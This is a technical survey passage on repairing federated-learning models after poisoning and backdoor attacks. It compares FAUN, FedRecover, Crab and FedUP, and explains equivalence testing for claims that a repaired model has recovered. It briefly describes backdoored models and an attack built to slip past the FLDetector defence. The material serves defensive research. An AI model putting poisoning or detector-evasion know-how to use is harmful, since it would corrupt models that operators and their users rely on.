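Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) present FAUN in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*. They start from the poisoned model and try to push it out of the region where the attackers left it, using each malicious client's last ten updates and a small clean dataset held by the server. Since the server doesn't know in advance which clients are malicious, it has to keep the last ten rounds of updates from every client.

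The server averages each attacker's ten updates to estimate the direction in which that client was pushing the model. It then adjusts this direction slightly, within a fixed limit, to make the loss on the clean dataset as high as possible. The adjusted direction represents the worst outcome the attacker might have been aiming for. For ten rounds, the server combines the honest clients' updates with a step meant to cancel these directions. The honest clients then train as usual for another 40 rounds.

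The equations in the paper don't quite match this description. As printed, the cancelling step has the same sign as the malicious updates in the original training, so it would increase the model's loss further. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed sign, the method first damages the model and then relies on the honest clients to rebuild it, which is closer to what FedUP does.

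| Task | Untargeted attack: poisoned, FAUN, retrained | Backdoor: accuracy with FAUN and retrained | Backdoor: attack success with FAUN and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.4%, 96.3%, 97.8% | 97.3%, 97.8% | 0.5%, 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3%, 82.2%, 84.5% | 84.4%, 84.5% | 1.3%, 0.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 56.8%, 89.4%, 90.3% | 90.2%, 90.3% | 2.7%, 0.7% |

After untargeted attacks, FAUN's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.3 points below the retrained model's. After backdoor attacks, the gap was at most half a point. The attack success rate was always somewhat higher than with retraining, so some of the backdoor may remain.

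Zhao and colleagues also looked for traces with a membership test, which uses the model's answers to infer whether a given example was in the expelled clients' training data. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test was right in 48.3% of cases for the retrained MNIST model, 51.9% for FAUN, 58.2% for FedRecover and 69.3% for FedEraser, an earlier method that rescales stored updates as Crab does. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, since the model repaired with FedEraser scored 95.3%, only a point less than FAUN's.

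### Comparing the methods

Zhao and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same problem, MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious, and evenly distributed data.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Seconds, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.8% | 97.8% | 406 |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 97.3% | 124 |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 91.8% | 490 |
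| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 376 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 790 |

FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining here. Jiang and colleagues also found it slower, at 2.67 seconds per round on MNIST compared with 1.47 for retraining. FedRecover reduces the clients' work but adds to the server's, and a simulation runs both on the same machines. If the clients were slow phones, FedRecover could be faster than retraining.

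In Zhao's experiment, FedRecover's accuracy was five to seven points below that of retraining, although Cao and colleagues had found no difference. This may be partly because each client made five passes over its data per round, so its update was the sum of many steps, while FedRecover's correction formula is for a single gradient. Cao and colleagues had also tuned the spacing of exact rounds on other training runs, and it may not have suited this one. Operators should test FedRecover on a simulation of their actual training procedure before assuming that it will match retraining.

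FAUN's lead is also hard to interpret because it uses clean data and the other methods don't. The comparison omits plain fine-tuning on the same data, which Cao and colleagues found could match FedRecover on MNIST, so it doesn't show how much FAUN's cancelling step adds.

The next table lists what each method requires and how close it came to retraining in the original paper's experiments.

| Method | What the server stores | Clean data | Accuracy compared with retraining |
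|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | all models and all clients' updates | none | about equal |
| Crab | 42% of the updates | none | 5.2 points lower with half the clients malicious |
| FedUP | clients' models from the last round | none | compared only with the poisoned model: 2 points lower to 4 higher |
| FAUN | updates from the last ten rounds | a small set | 0.1 to 2.3 points lower |

### Choosing which clients help with the repair

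All these methods use every available retained client, or those whose updates the server happened to store. Nguyen and Pham ask whether a smaller, well-chosen group would be enough. During training, their server keeps one vector and two numbers for each client. The vector is the average direction of the client's updates to the network's last layer. One number measures how much the client took part, and the other measures how well its updates agreed with the combined update. The server gives more weight to rounds in which the clients' gradients suddenly grow, on the theory that these are critical learning periods.

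When the server has to remove a client, it gives each retained client $i$ the score

$$\beta\,\bar s_i + (1-\beta)(1 - c_i).$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the client's past agreement with the combined update, $c_i$ is the similarity between its average direction and that of the removed clients, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Only the clients with the highest scores take part in the repair. Nguyen and Pham report about 69% less communication and 57% to 61% less computation than retraining with everyone. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, accuracy on the retained clients' data was up to 6.9 points higher than with the best rival method.

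The attack scenario has a single client with falsified labels, which is much milder than a group of attackers that can send anything. The score can also work against recovering accuracy, because it favours clients that are unlike the removed one. This is meant to avoid teaching the model again what it is supposed to forget, which is sensible when an ordinary client asks the server to forget its data. But when the removed client was an attacker, retained clients with similar genuine data can best make up for the loss. If the attacker had many pictures of ships and only one honest client also has them, the score may leave that client out, so the operator should check the accuracy on each class before settling on a small group.

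The same distinction matters when reading other work on federated unlearning, the general name for removing a client's influence from a model. Much of it concerns honest clients who want to withdraw. Romandini and colleagues ran one such test on CIFAR-10 with ten honest clients. Before the removal, the model classified 74% of the departing client's images correctly, and afterwards 56%, the same as on images it had never seen. FedUP took three rounds to reach this result and FedEraser took 20. Success in such a test is weak evidence that a method will remove a backdoor, because an honest client's updates are not designed to survive removal.

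### Rollback, approximate repair or retraining

An operator who has just expelled a group of attackers can choose among these remedies as follows.

1. **Look for a model from before the attackers' first round.** The server may not know when the attack began, but it can look up when each expelled client first took part. If someone registered fake clients in round 1,500 of 2,000, the model from just before that round is clean, provided the detector found them all, and 500 rounds of honest training complete it. This seldom works if the attackers were there from the start. With five of them among 10,000 clients and 100 clients per round, the first will turn up around round 20 on average.

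2. **If no such model exists, work out what retraining would cost.** The operator should count rounds, the clients' time and battery use, and the number of retained clients who can still be reached. If the cost is acceptable, retraining is the best choice. It also removes the need to argue about how close an approximation has come.

3. **Prefer retraining if the attack may have included a backdoor with an unknown trigger.** Without the trigger, the operator can't measure the attack success rate, so an approximate repair is hard to verify. A retrained model is safer even at a high price.

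4. **Otherwise, choose an approximate method by what is available.** With a full archive of updates, FedRecover is the natural candidate, and Crab needs less than half of it. If the server kept only the last few rounds, FedUP is an option as long as most clients are honest. A server with a representative clean dataset should try plain fine-tuning first and use FAUN only if it does better.

5. **Keep the robust aggregation rule during the repair unless detection is certain.** Attackers who escaped detection take part in retraining and in every exact round of FedRecover.

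6. **Use a quick repair to bridge the gap if the service cannot stop.** A method that needs only a few rounds can supply an interim model while the retained clients train its replacement from scratch. Once the retrained model is ready, the operator can also compare the two and find out how well the quick method would have done alone.

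## Testing whether a measurable accuracy gap remains

After repairing a model or training it under a defence, the operator compares its accuracy with a baseline. DRACO returns exactly the model that attack-free training would have produced, so the operator can compare the parameters instead. With almost any other method, the two accuracies will differ a little. Suppose the baseline model classifies 90.0% of 10,000 test images correctly and the repaired model 89.6%. The 0.4-point gap may be residual harm from the attack, but it may also come from the particular test images or the random numbers used in training.

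### Why "no significant difference" does not show recovery

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the two models are equally accurate. If they don't, either the models are equally accurate or the test was too small to detect the difference.

For two models scored on the same images, a standard choice is McNemar's test, one of five that Dietterich (1998) compared in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. It uses only the images that exactly one of the models gets right. If only the baseline is right on $b$ images and only the repaired model on $c$, the test statistic is

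$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the models were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so such a value counts as significant.

On a test set of only 200 images, with $b = 12$ and $c = 6$, the repaired model is 3 points worse, but the statistic is $25/18 \approx 1.4$, so the difference is not significant. The data are compatible with a true gap of about −0.5 to 6.5 points, so an operator who reports "no significant difference" has not ruled out a loss of six points. An even smaller test set would have made a nonsignificant result easier to get. Very large test sets cause the opposite problem. If only one of the two models is right on 6% of a million images, a gap of 0.1 points is highly significant, though few users would notice it.

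### An equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The operator first fixes a margin $\delta$, the largest gap that would still count as recovery. The test assumes that the true gap is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and the operator may claim recovery only if the data reject both possibilities. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that this procedure, known as two one-sided tests (TOST), is equivalent to requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side has its own test with a 5% error rate, so if the true gap is exactly $\delta$, the upper end of the interval falls below $\delta$ by chance about one time in twenty.

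With $n$ test images, the estimated gap and its standard error are

$$\hat g = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Suppose that in the comparison of 90.0% with 89.6%, the baseline alone is right on 320 images and the repaired model alone on 280. The gap is 0.40 points and its standard error is about 0.24, so the 90% interval is $0.40 \pm 1.645 \times 0.24$, or about 0.0 to 0.8 points. The repaired model therefore passes with a 1-point margin but fails with a 0.5-point margin. McNemar's statistic is 2.5, so the difference is not statistically significant, whichever margin is chosen.

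The model has failed to recover by the stricter standard only if the interval for the gap lies entirely above 0.5 points. If the interval includes 0.5, the model fails the stricter test, but the gap may still be smaller than that, and more data could settle the question either way.

Comparing the models image by image makes the test much more precise. The accuracy of one model at 90% on 10,000 images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000}$, or 0.30 points. If the operator knew only the two accuracies and treated them as independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.42 points and the interval would run from −0.3 to 1.1, which extends past even the 1-point margin. The operator therefore needs to save both models' answers to every image, in the same order. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, calls its equivalence claim "suggestive"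 because it kept the outcomes for each condition but did not link them across conditions, which ruled out a paired test on 5,000 items.

A gap can be distinguishable from zero and still pass an equivalence test. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), two models differed by 0.115 on a five-point rating scale, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. One model probably scored slightly higher, but the whole interval was within the margin of 0.25.

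A repaired model can fail the test by being much more accurate than its baseline. Malicious updates rarely improve a model, so a large advantage suggests a problem with the baseline. The baseline may have trained for fewer rounds, or its run may have included an attacker that the detector missed.

### Choosing the margin

Knopov and Shvai recommend setting the margin before the experiment, at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. Fixing it in advance matters because the choice of margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared pairs of language models and found five of ten pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten with a margin of 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a main margin of 5 percentage points and also gave results for 3 and 7. Publishing the interval itself is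 better still, since readers can then apply their own margin.

The margin should also be well below the accuracy lost to the attack. If the attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, an unrepaired model could pass a test with a 2-point margin.

### Variation between training runs

The calculation above treats the two models as fixed and only the test images as random, which is right for an operator deciding whether to deploy one repaired model. A researcher who claims that a *method* restores accuracy has to show that it would do so again with different random seeds. Dietterich makes the same distinction between comparing classifiers and comparing learning algorithms, and warns that McNemar's test does not measure variation from the training data or from randomness inside the algorithm.

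That variation can easily exceed half a percentage point. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds, the numbers that determine all the random choices in a run. Final accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial parameters generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. The total variation was of the same order as the typical improvement from one published method to the next.

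Suppose a researcher trains five baseline models and five repaired ones, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.19.$$

With so few runs, the multiplier for the interval is 1.86 instead of 1.645, so the interval extends 0.35 points on each side of the average gap. If the average gap is 0.4 points, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.75 points. To pass a 0.5-point margin, the average gap must be below 0.15 points, and even a perfect repair would often exceed that by chance.

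Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs needed. If the true gap is zero and the run-to-run standard deviation is $s$, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly

$$n \ge 17\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per condition. They advise using at least five whatever the result, because the formula is unreliable below that. The table applies their version for small samples, which gives slightly higher numbers.

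| Standard deviation between runs | Runs for a 1-point margin | Runs for a 0.5-point margin | Runs for a 0.25-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| 1.0 points | 18 | 70 | 275 |

These numbers assume a perfect repair. If the true gap is 0.2 points, showing equivalence within the 0.5-point margin in the first row takes about 14 runs instead of eight. Knopov and Shvai began this work after one of Knopov's experiments failed to establish equivalence with two runs per method. They later calculated that two runs had only about a 3% chance of success and that 12 were needed.

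### Which uncertainty answers which question

| Question | What to compare | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this repaired model as accurate as this baseline model on new images? | The two models, image by image | Test images |
| Does the method restore accuracy on this test set? | Several runs of each kind | Training runs |
| Does the method restore accuracy on new images of the same kind? | Several runs of each kind, image by image | Both |

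A larger test set reduces only the uncertainty from sampling test items, and more runs reduce only the uncertainty from variation between training runs. If the claim is about a method, treating the trained models as fixed can be badly misleading. In simulations where runs varied a lot, Knopov and Shvai found that nominal 95% intervals based only on resampling the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs they averaged.

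For the second question, the only uncertainty is the spread of accuracies across runs on the shared test set, so the researcher should not add the 0.30 points for test images. On one language task, adding the uncertainty from test items would have raised the number of runs required from five to 20. For the third question, Knopov and Shvai resample runs and test items together, but the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow with two or three runs.

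None of these formulas handles rare failures well. If a repair fails completely in one run out of ten, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time, and their average won't show the problem. Such failures could happen when the server samples more attackers than its rule tolerates. A report should therefore give the accuracy of every run, or at least the lowest.

### Pairing runs

The researcher can also pair each baseline run with a repaired run that has the same initial model, division of data among clients, honest and malicious clients, clients sampled in each round and order of batches. All of these should vary from one pair to the next, since Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible. The researcher then analyses only the accuracy gap within each pair. Suppose five pairs have gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 points. The mean is 0.4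 and the standard error is 0.07. With the multiplier for five pairs, 2.13, the 90% interval is 0.25 to 0.55, less than half as wide as the interval from unpaired runs.

Using the same seed for both runs is not enough in federated learning if all clients draw from one stream of random numbers. If the server excludes client 7, client 8 receives the numbers that client 7 would have used, and every later batch changes. To prevent this, the excluded client can keep drawing its numbers without training, as in Malkani's control runs, or each client can have its own seed.

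Pairing helps only if the two accuracies in a pair tend to rise and fall together. In two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, models trained from the same seed had slightly negatively correlated accuracies, so a paired experiment would have needed 36 and 28 training runs in total, compared with 28 and 20 without pairing. In a federation, sharing the data division and the client list probably helps more than sharing the initial parameters, but this should be tested in a pilot. Using the same seed also doesn't remove all randomness. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) notes that graphics processors may schedule parallel operations in a different order each time, so two runs with identical seeds can still produce different models.

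### Classes, clients and backdoors

A model can pass the equivalence test on overall accuracy even if it can no longer recognize a sufficiently rare class. Overall accuracy is especially misleading when one class dominates. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 71% on balanced data, but the average of the ten class accuracies was only 52%. The test set must also have been unbalanced, because the two figures would be equal on a balanced one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% on balanced data, while the average over classes fell to 27%.

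The test for each class needs a wider margin than the overall test because it uses fewer images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If exactly one of the two models is right on 6% of them, the 90% interval extends about 1.3 points on each side, so no class could pass a 1-point margin. A 3-point margin would be workable. Requiring every class to pass makes a true claim harder to establish but does not increase the risk of a false one. If each of ten classes independently has a 90% chance of passing, all ten pass only 35% of the time.

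A repair may also affect clients differently. Suppose 100 clients have equal amounts of test data, and a repair improves accuracy by 0.5 points for 90 of them and lowers it by 8 points for the other ten. The average falls by only 0.35 points. Khan and colleagues measured individual clients' accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. FedRecover raised the global accuracy of a poisoned model from 66% to 74%. But when the detector missed half of the attackers and expelled half of the honest clients, every client's accuracy ended below the poisoned model's global accuracy of 66%.

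A single client rarely has enough test data for an equivalence test. With 20 images and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9 points, so some clients will seem to lose a lot of accuracy by chance. A practical check is to count the clients that lose more than, say, 10 points between the baseline and the repaired model, and compare this with the number that lose as much between two baseline runs with different seeds. The count should include excluded clients that may be honest, because they may still use the model.

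For a backdoor, the operator compares attack success rates instead of accuracies. Suppose the operator tests both models on 1,000 images with the trigger. The repaired model alone chooses the attacker's class on nine images, and the clean model alone does so on three. The repaired model's attack success rate is then 0.6 points higher, and the upper end of the 90% interval for the gap is about 1.2 points. The repaired model passes if the operator set the limit at 2 points beforehand. Only the upper end matters because a rate below the clean model's does no harm. The result applies only to the tested trigger.

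### How papers on federated defences report gaps

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and recorded how each was evaluated.

| Choice in the evaluation | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | about 30% |
| Identically distributed data on all clients | about 50% |
| One gradient per client per round, which converges slowly | about 40% |
| Simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
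| A large federation in which few clients train each round | 24% |
| Results for individual clients | 4% |

MNIST is a poor test of recovery because an attack may barely lower accuracy on it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to its simple, balanced and clearly separated classes, which can make a method seem to generalise better than it does. When Khan and colleagues attacked a trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by only a point or two on MNIST but by as much as 50 on CIFAR-10.

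They also re-tested FedRecover, which had matched retraining in its original experiments. On MNIST it reached 91%, compared with 92% for training without an attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it fell 11 and 19 points short of that baseline. The baseline includes all the clients, so these gaps include the effect of losing a fifth of the clients' data. On the learning curve assumed earlier, that loss would explain only a little over one of the 11 points on FEMNIST. Estimation errors are a more likely cause, because FedRecover also fell short on these two datasets when there had been no attack.

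Comparing FedRecover with simple retraining that uses the same amount of client computation is also informative. In one of their tests, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients computed exact updates in 40 rounds, or 20% of the total. A new model trained for 40 rounds reached about 80%. Cao and colleagues had found FedRecover more accurate than retraining when clients processed only one small batch per round, so the training procedure can change which method is more accurate.

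Descriptions of experiments on uneven data need to specify how the data was divided, because the division can affect how much accuracy an attack removes. Khan and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST among clients in two common ways. The first forms groups of clients with similar data and gives every client the same amount. The second uses a Dirichlet distribution and lets both the size of each client's dataset and its mix of classes vary widely, as they do in practice. At the most uneven settings, a trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with the first method and 86% with the second when there was no attack. Under the same attack, it reached 75% and 59%.

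The measured accuracy gap also depends on which attack is tested. Khan and colleagues designed an attack against FLDetector in which malicious clients send almost exactly the update that the server predicts for them. In a test on MNIST with federated averaging, where 20% of clients were malicious, FLDetector missed all of them. A small gap under random noise or flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that the gap would stay small against attackers who know the defence.

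Zhang and colleagues complain that most studies test attacks and defences in isolation and with inconsistent settings. This makes accuracy gaps from different papers hard to compare, even if each gap is measured correctly. A gap of 0.5 points in two papers may not be equivalent if the baseline, data or attack differs.

### A checklist for a recovery claim

1. Name the baseline, and state which clients took part and which aggregation rule the server used.
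2. Fix the margins for overall accuracy, each class and the attack success rate before looking at the results.
3. Use the same training and scoring procedure for the baseline and the repaired run, and save every prediction.
4. Decide whether the claim concerns one model or a method. For a method, use at least five runs per condition, and more if the formula requires it.
5. Publish the gap with its 90% interval, along with the result of every run.
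6. Report the worst class and the clients that lost most, including any honest clients that the server may have excluded.
7. Test at least one task harder than MNIST, with uneven data and an attacker that knows the defence.
8. Include retraining with an equal number of rounds as a comparison.

A live system usually has no attack-free training run to compare against. If the operator can retrain once with only the retained clients, the result is a usable baseline for the repaired model, although the detector may have kept some malicious clients or removed some honest ones. Otherwise, the accuracy of the last model from before the attack can serve as a minimum. A repaired model that scores below this minimum has not recovered, but one that scores above it may still fall short, because training without the attack would have continued to improve the model.

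The comparison has to run on the clients' devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that restricted access to raw data makes federated systems especially hard to debug. However, the paired test needs little information. A client can run both models on examples it has kept out of training and report only how many examples each model got right that the other got wrong. Malicious clients can falsify these counts, so the operator should rely on clients it has reason to trust. It should also treat each client's gap as one observation, because examples from the same person are not independent. With 400 clients whose gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 90% interval extends 0.8 points on either side of the average gap.

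The operator can also run the attack and the repair in a simulated federation on public data, with a similar number of clients and similar heterogeneity, where all the baselines are available. If the repair leaves a 3-point gap in the simulation, the operator has no grounds for claiming a smaller one in the live system. A good result in the simulation is weaker evidence, because the real clients' data and the real attack may be harder to handle. The operator can then claim only that the live model is at least as accurate as the last trusted one and that the same repair left a gap below the margin in simulation.
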